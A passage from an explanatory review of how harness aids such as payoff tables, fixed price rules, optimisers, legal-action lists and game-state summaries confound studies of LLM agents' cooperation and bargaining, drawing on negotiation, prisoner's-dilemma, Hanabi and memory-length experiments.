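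The score also specifies what the buyer should value. A buyer that pays its full $500 for the right item gains no surplus but still scores 1.28 out of 3 (assuming a cost of $300), mostly for having acquired the item. The score therefore favours making a deal, whereas a buyer told only about its profit would be indifferent between paying $500 and walking away. The researchers also judged all the buyers by this score, though only some had seen it during the negotiation. A fairer test of arithmetic would give the buyer the difference between its limit and the offered price, which involves no guess about the seller and doesn't reward agreement.

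### How the size of the payoffs affects cooperation

A payoff table also shows the agent particular numbers. According to game theory, the scale of those numbers shouldn't matter. If every payoff is multiplied by the same positive number λ, each player still prefers the same outcomes and has the same best reply to every move. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models behave accordingly.

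Two copies of a model played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma without talking to each other. The prompt listed penalties for each player to minimise: 2 each if both cooperated, 6 each if both defected, and, if only one defected, 0 for the defector and 10 for the other player. The researchers multiplied these penalties by ten different values of λ, from 0.01 to 1,000, and kept the rest of the prompt the same. They ran five models in five languages, 10,000 games in total.

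| Model | Lowest cooperation rate | Highest cooperation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% (λ = 0.25) | 45% (λ = 1) |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% (λ = 0.01) | 68% (λ = 5) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% (λ = 1,000) | 87% (λ = 0.25) |
| Qwen3 235B | 40% (λ = 100) | 49% (λ = 0.1) |
| Grok 4.20 (non-reasoning) | 27% (λ = 0.01) | 91% (λ = 2) |

Every model's cooperation rate changed by more than chance would explain. Grok was the least cooperative of the five at the smallest scale and the most cooperative when λ was 2, so testing at only one of these scales could have produced very different rankings depending on which was chosen.

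The models moved in different directions as the scale changed. Han and colleagues averaged the results for each combination of model, language and scale, and calculated how much of the variation each factor accounted for. Scale alone accounted for 5.8 per cent, while the interaction between model and scale, which measures how differently the models responded to scale, accounted for 17.9 per cent. With a sixth model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the figures were 4.3 and 19.1 per cent. When Grok was removed from the original five models, scale alone accounted for only 0.9 per cent, which was not statistically significant, although each of the other four models still responded to scale in its own way.

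Harder arithmetic is unlikely to explain much of this variation. Grok cooperated 88 per cent of the time when the penalties were 20, 60 and 100, 65 per cent when they were 200, 600 and 1,000, and 87 per cent when they were 2,000, 6,000 and 10,000, although adding hundreds is no harder than adding thousands. Some of the variation also appears in the first round, before there is anything to add. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's cooperation varied 3.7 times as much across scales in the first round as in the rest of the game, although the smaller number of first-round decisions exaggerates the difference.

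The scale of the penalties also changed how models responded to an assigned disposition. Each agent's prompt included the line "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish". When none of the penalties was above 1, all five models cooperated more if the prompt called them selfish. At larger scales, Claude and Gemini cooperated more if it called them cooperative. Gemini went from cooperating 46 percentage points more under the selfish line to 22 points more under the cooperative one. Qwen and Grok cooperated more under the selfish line at every scale, perhaps because a suspect can "cooperate" with either a partner or the police.

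People also respond to the size of the stakes, but Han and colleagues note that these effects are usually modest, tend to run in one direction within a game and are clearest when the stakes are large relative to income. They offer several possible explanations for the models' behaviour, including how models represent small decimals and the fact that the prompt's story stays the same while the penalties change. Their design can't separate these explanations. Every version also includes numbers, so the study shows that the size of the displayed payoffs matters, but not what effect displaying payoffs has.

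This complicates any experiment that adds a payoff table. If the table converts cents into dollars, or shows ten-round totals beside single-round payoffs, it changes the size of the numbers as well as saving the agent a calculation. A rise in cooperation could come from either change. One remedy is to give the comparison group a table with the same units and layout but only the points that the agent already had, so that the two tables differ only in the totals. Repeating both versions at several scales would show whether the benefit of the totals depends on the units.

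### Games that withhold the payoff table

Some researchers leave the payoffs out on purpose. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, presented at a 2026 conference on multi-agent systems, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues argue that a model may have learned simple cooperative strategies for standard games during training. If a prompt ties actions directly to rewards, the model may retrieve one of those strategies instead of working out what to do. A payoff table could therefore raise cooperation by making the game recognisable, even if it doesn't improve the agent's arithmetic.

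In their game, agents share a renewable resource such as a fishery. Each agent chooses an effort e between 0 and 1 and harvests αeR, where R is the current stock and α is a measure of fishing efficiency. The stock left after the harvest, R⁺, then grows by

rR⁺(1 − R⁺/K),

where r is the growth rate and K is the most the environment can hold. Growth is greatest when R⁺ is K/2, at which point the resource produces rK/4 per round. The group can harvest this amount every round without running the stock down. Each agent also consumes a fixed amount per round and drops out if its accumulated wealth falls below zero, so taking too little is dangerous as well.

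Agents in the game that Gupta and colleagues built receive no reward function or payoff table. They see the stock, their own recent results and the results of some of their peers, and have to infer the consequences of their choices. In GovSim, by contrast, agents read in the prompt how the fish reproduce, so they can calculate the safe catch. Agents in Gupta and colleagues' game would first have to estimate the growth rate from experience.

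Gupta and colleagues report systematic differences between models in how well they sustain cooperation. Their main comparisons are between rich and scarce environments and between agents that start out altruistic and agents that start out selfish. A failure to cooperate in their game is harder to attribute to disposition than one in GovSim, since the agent may never have discovered how much it could safely take. The game also lets agents punish one another, learn from more successful peers and vote on a shared rule, so comparing its results with GovSim's would not isolate the effect of hiding the payoffs. Adding a payoff table to the game would be a useful experiment, but the table would fail the content test because it would depend on facts the agents have not been told, such as the growth rate.

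## Tools that choose the offer

With a table of its own totals, the buyer in the earlier example can see that middle/fast is worth 80 points, but it still has to decide whether to propose it. If it proposes a deal x, its expected result is

a(x)·u(x) + (1 − a(x))·v,

where u(x) is what the deal is worth to the buyer, a(x) is the chance that the seller accepts, and v is what the buyer expects to end up with after a refusal. A calculator supplies only u(x). Suppose v is 60, and the buyer thinks the seller would accept low/fast one time in ten and middle/fast nine times in ten. Proposing low/fast is then worth 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 60 = 64 points, and proposing middle/fast is worth 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 60 = 78.

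Two buyers with the same estimates could still choose differently, because one might be more willing than the other to give up points to reach an agreement. A tool that picks the offer makes this choice for them, either by recommending an action or by carrying one out, in the terms of the earlier classification. A higher deal rate may therefore reflect the tool's concessions rather than the model's willingness to agree.

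### A fixed price rule

*Measuring Bargaining Abilities of LLMs* (Xia, He and colleagues, 2024) introduced OG-Narrator, a method in which the model does not choose any of the prices it offers. The researchers collected price histories for 930 products sold on Amazon. They set the seller's cost at the lowest recorded price and the buyer's budget at 80 per cent of the highest, and showed each side only its own figure. For about 95 per cent of the products, some price would suit both sides. A version of GPT-3.5 Turbo played the seller.

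On each turn, a short program (the offer generator) computes a price for the buyer,

p = (0.5 + 0.5 × t/T) × B,

where B is the budget, t is the turn, counted from zero, and T is the maximum number of turns. If the seller is asking more than p, the buyer offers p. Otherwise the buyer accepts. The language model (the narrator) only writes the message that accompanies the price.

For a product whose highest recorded price is $100, the budget is $80. With a limit of five turns, a negotiation might go like this:

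| Turn t | Computed price p | Seller's latest price | Buyer's action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $40 | none yet | offers $40 |
| 1 | $48 | $85 | offers $48 |
| 2 | $56 | $70 | offers $56 |
| 3 | $64 | $60 | accepts $60 |

If the seller had stayed at $70, the buyer would have accepted that price on the next turn, when p reaches $72.

Xia and colleagues measure the buyer's profit as (B − D)/|B − C|, where D is the agreed price and C is the seller's cost. If the cost here is $51, the buyer's profit is 20/29, or 0.69. Buying at the seller's cost gives 1, and paying more than the budget gives a negative number. The table shows the results without and with the rule. The last column adds up the buyer's profit over the negotiations that ended without a formatting error.

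| Buyer | Deal rate, a price suits both | Deal rate, no price suits both | Buyer's total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 14% → 88% | 33% → 88% | −2 → 2,016 |
| Yi-6B | 27% → 83% | 17% → 77% | −123 → 1,799 |
| Yi-34B | 34% → 90% | 13% → 75% | −130 → 1,650 |
| Llama-2-70B | 47% → 86% | 34% → 81% | −361 → 1,396 |
| Baichuan2-13B | 31% → 78% | 23% → 71% | −217 → 1,316 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 32% → 76% | 17% → 82% | −63 → 1,049 |
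| Qwen-7B | 62% → 83% | 34% → 66% | −753 → 975 |

(The paper's abstract gives a rise in the deal rate from 26.67 to 88.88 per cent, which matches none of these models.)

Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model trained for basic coding rather than chat, made the largest profit. Without the rule, it completed 47 of the 930 negotiations in the required format. With the rule, it completed 890, partly because the program wrote the action for it. Phi-2 was the weakest model in the test, so its top result probably reflects the program rather than the model.

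Many of the new deals were also bad for the seller. Where no price suits both sides, the buyer's budget is no higher than the seller's cost. The rule never lets the buyer exceed its budget, so every new deal in that column left the seller with no profit or a loss. That column covers at most 44 negotiations per model. Even where a good deal was possible, the buyers' profits averaged between 1.25 and 2.5 per deal, and anything above 1 means that the seller sold below cost. A few products with a very small gap between budget and cost can inflate these averages, but Xia and colleagues also conclude that the ChatGPT seller was vulnerable. A seller that kept to its limit would have closed fewer of these deals.

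The models date from 2023, so their deal rates are out of date. The high deal rates in *TERMS-Bench* are a better guide to what current agents can do without a price rule. Haggling over the Amazon products was still difficult in 2025, though. *The Stackelberg Speaker* (2025), a study of persuasive communication, used the same product data with Gemini 2.5 Flash as both buyer and seller. It reports that buyers using existing prompting methods often struggled to stay profitable, and that its own method got them better terms.

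### Bad prices or stubborn buyers?

Xia and colleagues found that buyers made more deals once a program supplied reasonable prices, but this doesn't show that the buyers had lacked pricing skill. A rule that raises its offer every turn and never quits would also get more deals for a buyer that was only stubborn. Suppose one buyer cannot work out a sensible price, and another can but refuses to pay more than $50 for anything. Once the rule takes over, both offer $40, $48 and $56 and then accept $60. Apart from any effect of the wording, the experiment gives the same result for both. The rise in the deal rate measures how much worse the buyers' own offers were than the rule's, but not why they made them.

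The negotiations without the rule are more informative. Six of the seven models opened, on average, at between 81 and 100 per cent of their budget, while Phi-2 opened at 42 per cent. The lowest recorded price averaged 51 per cent of the highest, which puts a typical seller's cost at about 64 per cent of the buyer's budget. The six models were therefore usually offering more than the seller needed from the first turn, and more than they would offer under the rule until late in the negotiation, which a stubborn buyer would be unlikely to do.

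Some buyers had more basic problems. Qwen-7B mistook itself for the seller from the start in 99 per cent of its conversations, and Baichuan2-13B did so in 69 per cent. Llama-2-70B, with a budget of $31.99 for a memory card, agreed to pay $34.50 and called this a good compromise. In another negotiation, the same model had a budget of $323.99 for a monitor that had cost the seller $237.99. It offered $350, then $375, then $385, all well above what it should have paid. The seller wrongly judged these offers to be below its cost and eventually quit. The failure counts against the buyer's deal rate, even though the seller made the mistake about cost.

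For these old models, incompetence is a better explanation than stubbornness over price. The evidence for this comes from the opening bids and the transcripts, and the improvement under the rule adds almost nothing to it.

A buyer can also close fewer deals because it bargains better. One of the researchers played the buyer for 20 of the products and opened at 69 per cent of the budget on average. The researcher closed 5 of 14 feasible deals for a total profit of 1.11, while ChatGPT closed 9 of 17 for 0.25. The samples are tiny, but they show how a rule that always concedes could raise a buyer's deal rate even when the buyer had good reasons to hold out.

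Changing the model or its prompt can improve bargaining without handing the offer to a program. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) reports that buyers did substantially better when the prompt explicitly told them to reason about the opponent, so they presumably had some skill they weren't using. Training had a larger effect in *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), where it raised the deal rate of a Qwen3-30B seller from 35.5 per cent to 82.8 per cent. The seller's rate of selling below cost also fell from 14.8 per cent to zero, which makes this a much better result than a rise in deals alone. But training can change a model's tendencies as well as its abilities, so the improvement doesn't show which had been at fault.

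### An optimiser that forms the counteroffers

Other designs leave more of the decision to the model. In *ASTRA* (2025), Kwon, Hae and colleagues describe an agent that first interprets the other side's behaviour. It then generates possible counteroffers with a linear programming solver, a program that finds the best value of a weighted sum within given limits. Finally, it picks one by assessing the strategy behind each offer and the chance that the other side will accept it.

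Suppose the buyer from the earlier example uses an optimiser to find its best deal that leaves the seller with at least 45 points. The optimiser returns middle/fast, worth 80 to the buyer. If the buyer believes the seller needs 50 points, it returns low/slow, worth 70. The search is correct both times, but whether the seller accepts depends on the buyer's guess about what the seller needs.

Kwon and colleagues report that, in simulations and in evaluations with people, the agent adapted to an opponent's shifting stance and achieved favourable outcomes. But pushing for better terms can lead to fewer deals. Suppose an optimiser raised an agent's average score per completed deal from 20 to 24, but also raised the share of negotiations that ended without a deal from 5 to 20 per cent. If a failed negotiation scores zero, the average over all negotiations would rise only from 19 to 19.2.

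The tool's own way of bargaining would be enough to explain the change in deal rate in that case, and also why Xia and colleagues' buyers appeared more cooperative with the price rule. An experimenter who looked only at the deal rate might instead conclude that the optimiser had made the model less cooperative. Kwon and colleagues also built tit-for-tat reciprocity into their agent, so when it answers a concession with a concession, the cause may be the design rather than the model's own willingness to cooperate.

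### A procedure taken from game theory

In *Game-theoretic LLM*, Hua, Liu and colleagues (2024) guide the model's reasoning with a fixed procedure they call a workflow. They tested models including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and o1. In games where everyone knows the payoffs, the procedure has the model look for a move that is best whatever the other player does, or work backwards from the end of the game. In negotiations with private values, it has the model revise its beliefs about the other side after each message.

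The revision follows Bayes' rule. Suppose a buyer thinks its seller is equally likely to care mainly about price or mainly about delivery. A seller who cares mainly about price would refuse a certain offer 90 per cent of the time, and one who cares mainly about delivery would refuse it 30 per cent of the time. After a refusal, the probability that the seller cares mainly about price is 0.45/(0.45 + 0.15), or 75 per cent. A model could do this calculation without help, so a workflow that stopped here would mostly save the model work.

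But Hua and colleagues also build in standards of fairness. An allocation is envy-free if no party prefers another party's share, and Pareto optimal if nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse. If an agent's instructions are only to maximise its own points, a procedure that steers it towards an envy-free division gives it a new goal. The workflow would then fail the rules test from earlier, and two agents that followed it might agree more often simply because both were looking for a fair split.

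Hua and colleagues report that the workflow brought negotiated allocations close to the optimum and made agents less susceptible to exploitation. The first benefit does not guarantee the second, because an agent that infers its partner's preferences from messages and proposes a fair division can still lose out if the partner misrepresents those preferences. The researchers therefore ask whether it is rational for an agent to adopt the workflow, and test negotiations in which both agents, one agent or neither agent uses it. This comparison could also help explain why agreement improves. If it improves only when both agents use the workflow, the improvement may come from the shared procedure rather than from either model's skill or goodwill.

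### A choice of bargaining strategies

In *Strategic Tool Enhanced AI Agent for Multi-Issue Negotiation* (Kitashima, Higa and Fujita, 2026), a tool suggests offers and the model makes the final decision. The tool implements five bargaining strategies. Three concede at different speeds as the deadline approaches, and two are forms of tit for tat that respond to the opponent's last one or two moves. The model chooses a strategy, sees the offer or response that the tool returns, and then writes its own action. If it tries to act without calling the tool, the harness makes it start again.

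OpenAI's o4-mini negotiated over six issues with five options each, giving 15,625 possible deals. It faced nine automated opponents, ten times each. Its average utility, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.542 without the tool and 0.628 with it, a gain of about 16 per cent. Three opponents account for about three-quarters of that gain. Against one of them, AgentGG, the average rose from 0.376 to 0.628, but against AgentK it fell from 0.356 to 0.346. The choice of model still mattered, since GPT-4.1 mini averaged only 0.422 with the same tool.

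Kitashima and colleagues attribute the improvement to reductions in both premature concessions and excessive stubbornness. The average length of the negotiations hardly changed, but individual lengths varied less. Against AgentGG, for example, the mean went from 48.1 to 46.9 turns, while the standard deviation fell from 24.8 to 15.6. This fits an agent that used to give in too early in some runs and hold out too long in others. But "stubbornness" here describes the agent's offers, and an agent that didn't know how fast to concede could make the same offers as one that disliked conceding.

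With the tool, o4-mini reached agreement in every negotiation. The paper doesn't give its agreement rate without the tool, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from extra deals. If a failed negotiation is worth nothing and the deals were equally good with and without the tool, an agreement rate of 86 per cent without it would explain the whole gain. If o4-mini already reached agreement every time without the tool, the gain must have come from better terms.

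### Letting the model refuse

A small change to these designs would help separate poor pricing from unwillingness. The harness would show the model the program's offer as a suggestion it can refuse, then record both the suggestion and what the model did. Kitashima and colleagues' agent comes close to this, because the model writes the final action, but they don't report how often it departed from the tool's offer.

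Under Xia and colleagues' price rule, the buyer with the $80 budget would see a suggestion of $64 on turn 3. If the seller is still asking $70, the buyer's response could be any of these:

| Buyer's response | Likely reading |
|---|---|
| Offers $64 | Willing to make this concession once it has the figure |
| Offers $50 | Reluctant to concede, or expects the seller to come down |
| Quits | Unwilling to go on, or wrongly believes that no deal is possible |
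| Offers $90 | Has lost track of its budget |

The last three rows call for different remedies, but a count of refusals would group them together. The record therefore needs to include the direction and size of each departure, as well as the number of departures.

The full comparison has four versions: no help, a table of the buyer's own profit at each price, a suggested offer that the model can refuse, and the same offer imposed by the harness. Suppose the deal rates were 40, 42, 80 and 85 per cent, respectively. The table would have made little difference, and the model would have accepted most of the suggested concessions, so its earlier failures would look like trouble finding a good offer. If the rates were instead 40, 42, 45 and 85 per cent, and the model kept replacing the suggestions with lower bids, the high rate under the imposed offer would come mainly from overriding the model.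 Unwillingness to concede would then be a more plausible explanation, though the model might also have distrusted the suggestions.

A model may also follow suggestions out of obedience, as Cremonini's agents did with their lawyer's advice. Experimenters can check for this by including a few suggestions that the buyer ought to refuse, such as $90 on a budget of $80. They can also use two programs in different runs, one that concedes steadily and one that stays near its opening price until the last few turns. An obedient model would follow both programs, but a stubborn one would follow only the second and refuse the concessions suggested by the first.

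Some models may ignore a suggestion because they hardly adjust their offers to anything. *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) proposes a Concession-Rigidity Index to measure how rigid a series of offers is. When Shah and colleagues varied the strength of each side's position, GPT-4.1-nano as a seller kept opening near the top of its price range. Such an agent would score as stubborn, though it may only have failed to take its position into account. To help distinguish stubbornness from this failure, researchers could ask the model, in a separate copy of the conversation, what the suggested offer is worth and whether the other side is likely to accept it. A model that answers both questions correctly and still refuses a good offer is much more likely to be unwilling to negotiate than one that can't answer them.

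## Lists of legal actions and summaries of the game state

A pricing program makes a decision for the agent. Lists of legal actions and summaries of the game state are milder kinds of help that leave the decision to the agent. The list saves it from working out which moves the rules allow, and the summary saves it from reconstructing the current position from a long history.

An agent without such lists and summaries can seem to act in bad faith when it has only misread the position. In the board game Diplomacy, players negotiate, write orders for their armies and then reveal them all at once. Suppose England promises to support a French attack on Belgium and orders its army in Wales to do so. Wales does not border Belgium, so the order is invalid, the army stays put and the attack fails. This looks to France like a broken promise. A list of legal orders could have prevented the mistake,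 but only if England had it before making the promise.

### What a list of legal actions changes

A list of legal actions can give an agent information about the game's history as well as its rules. In chess, a player may castle only if neither the king nor the rook involved has moved before. An agent that sees only the current board can't always tell whether they have, but it can infer from a list that includes castling that they haven't. To separate help with the rules from help with memory, an experimenter would have to give two groups of agents the full record of moves and give only one group the list.

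How the harness handles a reply that isn't on the list also matters. Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents*, describe ALEM, a survival game in which teams of three agents explore, mine, build and fight. The prompt lists the legal actions. If the harness cannot match an agent's reply to one of them, it asks again, and after repeated failures the agent does nothing that turn. The harness could read at least 98 per cent of the actions from eleven of the thirteen models tested, but only 61 to 64 per cent of those from Gemma-4-26B-A4B. Some ALEM tasks require two agents to strike the same rock in the same step, and an agent that stands idle because its reply was badly formatted looks the same as one that chose not to help.

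A list can also influence which action a model chooses. An alphabetical list puts "cooperate" above "defect", so a model that favours the first option would look cooperative. The same move may be labelled "share the data" or "send message 3", and only the first label sounds generous. Listing an option, whether a helpful trade or a theft, may also lead an agent to consider it when it would otherwise have overlooked it.

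An experimenter can check for these effects by shuffling the list on every turn and repeating the game with neutral labels. If providing the list increases cooperation regardless of order and labels, and also reduces illegal moves, trouble with the rules is a likely explanation for the earlier failures. If illegal moves disappear but cooperation stays the same, something else was preventing cooperation.

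### GPT-4 at Hanabi

The card game Hanabi gives a good example of how little a list can achieve. Two to five players work together to build five stacks of cards, one for each colour, in order from 1 to 5. Players can see everyone's cards except their own. On each turn, a player does one of three things:

- give a teammate a clue that points out all the cards of one colour or one number in the teammate's hand, which costs one of the team's eight clue tokens
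- discard a card, which earns a token back
- play a card, which costs the team one of its three lives if the card does not fit on a stack.

The team scores a point for every card on the stacks, up to 25. The game ends when the lives run out or one round after the deck runs out.

Sudhakar, Nekoei and colleagues (2025), in *A Generalist Hanabi Agent*, gave GPT-4 a written description of the game's state and its legal moves. GPT-4 avoided losing lives for long stretches but never scored more than 3 or 4 points, which the researchers attributed to poor planning. Knowing the legal moves was therefore far from enough, but the researchers did not test GPT-4 without the list, so the result doesn't show how much the list helped. They later tried o3-mini, a reasoning model (one trained to work through a problem at length before it answers), which did much better than GPT-4 but not as well as the best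 programs trained for Hanabi.

A list of legal moves may not help much, partly because a legal move in Hanabi can still be a terrible one. A player may always play any card in its hand, even one that is certain to cost a life. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) describes models that played high cards on stacks that weren't ready for them. One played a green 5 when the green stack had only reached 2, reasoning that this would add three points, although the prompt had stated that cards must be played in order. On the first turn of another game, Qwen3-4B concluded that it couldn't play any card because no stack existed yet, although any 1 starts a stack. It then reasoned that it had to discard a card to gain a clue token, when the team already had all eight. These models needed to know what each move would do, which a list of legal moves doesn't include.

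The wording of actions may also affect how well agents cooperate. Sudhakar and colleagues trained two kinds of Hanabi agent that read the game state as text. One kind also read each available action as text, while the other chose from a fixed set of outputs. The agents that read the actions played better with partners from separate training runs. But these were small networks trained on Hanabi, so the result is only weak evidence of how a chat model would respond to a reworded list.

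### Watson, Sherlock and Mycroft

Ramesh and colleagues varied how much of Hanabi's bookkeeping the harness did. They tested seventeen models, none newer than 2025, in teams of copies of the same model. Each model played ten games at each team size from two to five players. In every game, the agents chose from a list of legal moves, so the list cannot explain any differences between versions of the harness.

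The researchers named the three versions after characters from the Sherlock Holmes stories. All three give the agent the basic state of the game, such as its teammates' cards and the remaining tokens, but they differ in how they handle clues.

| | Watson | Sherlock | Mycroft |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What clues have directly revealed** | Harness supplies it for every player | Harness supplies it for every player | Harness supplies it for the agent's own cards only |
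| **What clues have ruled out** | Not supplied | Harness supplies it for every player | Agent works it out and keeps notes |

Suppose a teammate tells an agent that cards 2 and 4 in its hand are blue, which means that cards 1, 3 and 5 are not. A few turns later, another teammate tells it that card 3 is a 1. The blue 1 is already on the table, and no other stack has been started. Card 3 must be a 1 of another colour, so it is safe to play.

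An agent in the Watson version sees only that card 3 is a 1. It can't tell whether it already held the card when it received the blue clue, so the card might be another blue 1, and playing a second blue 1 would lose a life. Hanabi has three 1s of each colour. With one blue 1 on the table and no other 1s in view, two of the remaining fourteen 1s are blue, so playing the card appears to have a one in seven chance of losing a life. The Sherlock version lists the colours and numbers each card could still be, with blue ruled out for card 3.

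This list of possibilities passes the content test because it follows from clues that the agent has already seen. But Sherlock adds general advice on Hanabi strategy, the number of copies of each card in the deck, and instructions to calculate the probabilities for each card before choosing a move. The advice leaves the agent less to decide for itself. The list saves the agent from working out the possibilities, but the instructions give it more arithmetic to do.

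This may be why its effects differed so much between models. Averaged over team sizes, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-3-mini scored about 2.7 points more with Sherlock than with Watson, while o4-mini gained only 0.6. Almost all the non-reasoning models did worse with Sherlock. The GPT-4.1 models lost 2.4 points on average, Grok-3 lost 3.9 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost 4.1.

Ramesh and colleagues found that the non-reasoning models could generally follow a simple instruction such as "always play the safe move", but often became confused when they had to calculate probabilities. Most of them also played fewer turns with Sherlock, which suggests that they ran out of lives sooner. Mistral Medium 3, however, improved. Without Sherlock, it tended to give clues until it had no tokens left and then play or discard at random, so it probably benefited from learning how to play.

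Help can also change an agent's style of play. With Watson, o4-mini discarded cards only when the team had run out of clue tokens, but with Sherlock it discarded more often. Its goal was the same in both versions, though an observer who saw only the moves might conclude that its willingness to save clues for its teammates had changed.

### Did the deductions help?

Ramesh and colleagues tested what each part of the prompt contributed by having five copies of Grok-3-mini play the same deal ten times with each of several prompts. One prompt came from SPIN-Bench, an earlier benchmark that also lists what each card could be.

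| Prompt | Average score out of 25 |
|---|---|
| Watson | 12.2 |
| SPIN-Bench | 14.5 |
| SPIN-Bench without the deductions | 15.4 |
| SPIN-Bench without the deductions or the discard pile | 14.2 |
| Sherlock | 16.1 |

Deleting the deductions raised the score by 0.9 points. With ten runs of a single deal, this could easily be chance, and it would be a mistake to conclude that the deductions did harm. But the result gives no sign that they helped. Ramesh and colleagues suggest that the agents weren't using them to calculate probabilities, which would be a failure of uptake. (Watson's score is also less reliable than it looks. One run ended with 3 points, and the average of the other nine was 13.2.)

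Sherlock did better than any of the SPIN-Bench versions, perhaps because its instructions made the agents use the deductions. Its strategy advice might also have been enough to raise the score without them. The table has no row for Sherlock without the deductions, so it can't distinguish these explanations. A fuller test would have four versions:

| | No instruction to calculate probabilities | Instruction to calculate probabilities |
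|---|---|---|
| **No deductions** | Basic prompt | Does the instruction help by itself? |
| **Deductions** | Do the deductions help by themselves? | Do they help more together? |

The strategy advice must be the same in all four versions. If only the version with both deductions and instructions did well, an experimenter who had added the deductions alone would wrongly conclude that bookkeeping was not the problem. Sherlock combines several kinds of help, so an experimenter cannot tell from a higher score which one mattered.

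Scores can differ more between harnesses than they usually do between Watson and Sherlock. SPIN-Bench reported a two-player score of 6 for DeepSeek-R1, whereas Ramesh and colleagues measured 14.2 with a simple prompt. SPIN-Bench doesn't report how many games it ran, so the cause of the gap is unclear. But anyone who took the 6 as a measure of how well DeepSeek-R1 cooperates would have badly underestimated it.

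### Agents that keep their own records

In the Mycroft version, the agent does the bookkeeping that the harness does in Sherlock. On each turn, it reads its notes from the previous turn, along with the earlier game state, its ratings of the possible moves, the move it chose and its reasons. It then updates its notes on what every player knows. Ramesh and colleagues tested four of the stronger reasoning models this way. Compared with Sherlock, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro each lost about 3.7 points, Grok-3-mini lost 2.1 and o3 lost 1.2.

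This is better evidence about bookkeeping than the comparison between Watson and Sherlock, because the main change is who keeps the record. The score of o4-mini fell by six times as much as it had risen from Watson to Sherlock, so with its own notes it scored about 3 points lower than with Watson. Watson supplies no deductions, but it includes an accurate, up-to-date list of what clues have directly revealed to every player. A short, reliable record seems to have helped o4-mini more than a long one that it had to maintain itself.

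The notes contained many errors. Ramesh and colleagues had o4-mini compare notes from five-player games with the game engine's deductions and score their accuracy, apparently on a scale from 0 to 1. It gave Grok-3-mini's notes 0.46 overall and its own notes 0.25. Both models did worst at carrying information forward from earlier turns, which includes tracking how cards change position after one leaves the hand. Such an error can last for many turns because the agent reads its mistaken notes back as facts. o4-mini also lost more points than Grok-3-mini in Mycroft, as expected if the notes were to blame, but two models are too few to show a pattern.

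Guesses in a record can also do harm. In a separate experiment, Ramesh and colleagues split the work among several agents, one of which read the history of moves and inferred what the teammates intended. In two-player games, its speculation made the results erratic, with one run reaching 23 points and a few others ending below 10. The researchers removed this agent from two-player games.

### What Hanabi can rule out

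All players in Hanabi receive the same score, so conflicting interests cannot explain the failures that remain in Sherlock. The best models averaged about 15 to 18 points, compared with 18 to 23 for experienced human players. Some of the gap may come from poor predictions of what teammates will do with a clue, and some from attitudes to risk. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, played aggressively until the team had lost two lives and then became cautious, sometimes too late.

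Training can reduce these failures without changing the harness. Qwen3-4B's score rose by 7.5 points in Sherlock and 6.6 in Mycroft after Ramesh and colleagues trained it with rewards based on another model's ratings of the possible moves. The players had nothing to gain from letting each other down before or after the training, so the most natural explanation is that the model got better at the game.

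Hanabi therefore provides a useful baseline for games in which players' interests conflict. A model that often misreads its teammates when they share a score will probably misread its opponents too, and some of its failures in a social dilemma will not come from selfishness. But the baseline is specific to the model and the task. The models that Ramesh and colleagues tested are at least a year old, and newer ones may keep far better records.

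### Longer histories in social dilemmas

In a social dilemma, better bookkeeping might even reduce cooperation. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) varied how many past rounds their agents could see, from none to 80. They tested seven open models in four games: the prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game (where players decide whether to contribute to a shared pot), the trust game (where an investment pays off only if the other player returns part of it) and the traveller's dilemma (where whoever claims less money earns a bonus). The agents in each game were copies of the same model. They were instructed to maximise long-term reward and told that another round would very probably follow each one, up to a limit of 500 rounds.

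Cooperation fell as the history grew in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. In the other 10, which Liu and colleagues call immune, it stayed at 95 per cent or more. The table shows the cooperation rate in four combinations.

| Model and game | No history | 2 rounds | 10 rounds | 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, prisoner's dilemma | 47% | 92% | 23% | 21% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, public goods | 0% | 75% | 23% | 4% |
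| Gemma-3-12B, trust game | 1% | 51% | 32% | 10% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, public goods | 3% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Agents that could not see past rounds usually cooperated little, as game theory would predict. Such an agent can neither reward cooperation nor punish defection, so its partner has no reason to cooperate. Showing agents even one or two past rounds usually raised cooperation sharply.

The decline after that is harder to explain as a bookkeeping failure. The extra rounds in the prompt are ones the agents have already played, so the agents don't have to remember them. If forgetting had been preventing cooperation, the longer record should have helped.

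But a longer record also preserves reasons to retaliate. Suppose an agent defects whenever it can see a past defection by its partner. If the partner defects once and then always cooperates, an agent that sees the last two rounds will punish it for two rounds, and one that sees the last 80 will do so for 80. The agent with the longer record cooperates much less, even though both follow the same rule without making a mistake.

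Liu and colleagues also had an agent that saw two rounds of history play the trust game against one that saw 80. The agent with the shorter history cooperated more, by 28 percentage points for Llama-4-Scout. Both agents were the same model playing the same game, so the gap is good evidence that the longer history itself made the agent less cooperative. An agent that sees only two rounds also can't hold earlier defections against its partner, whether or not it is inclined to forgive.

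### Replacing the history with a false one

A long history might reduce cooperation because of what it contains or because long prompts are hard to process. To find out which, Liu and colleagues kept 80 rounds in the prompt for the trust game but replaced all except the most recent with invented rounds in which both players had cooperated. They call this memory sanitization. When only two real rounds remained, cooperation rose substantially in all five models tested. The improvement shrank as they restored more real rounds.

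The agents could therefore cooperate with 80 rounds in the prompt, so the length alone was not stopping them. But the invented rounds gave the agents false information rather than saving them work, as an accurate summary would, so this test did not ablate bookkeeping. An agent that read its history perfectly and repaid cooperation with cooperation would also have become more cooperative. The result is consistent with the idea that the agents were retaliating, which is a matter of disposition.

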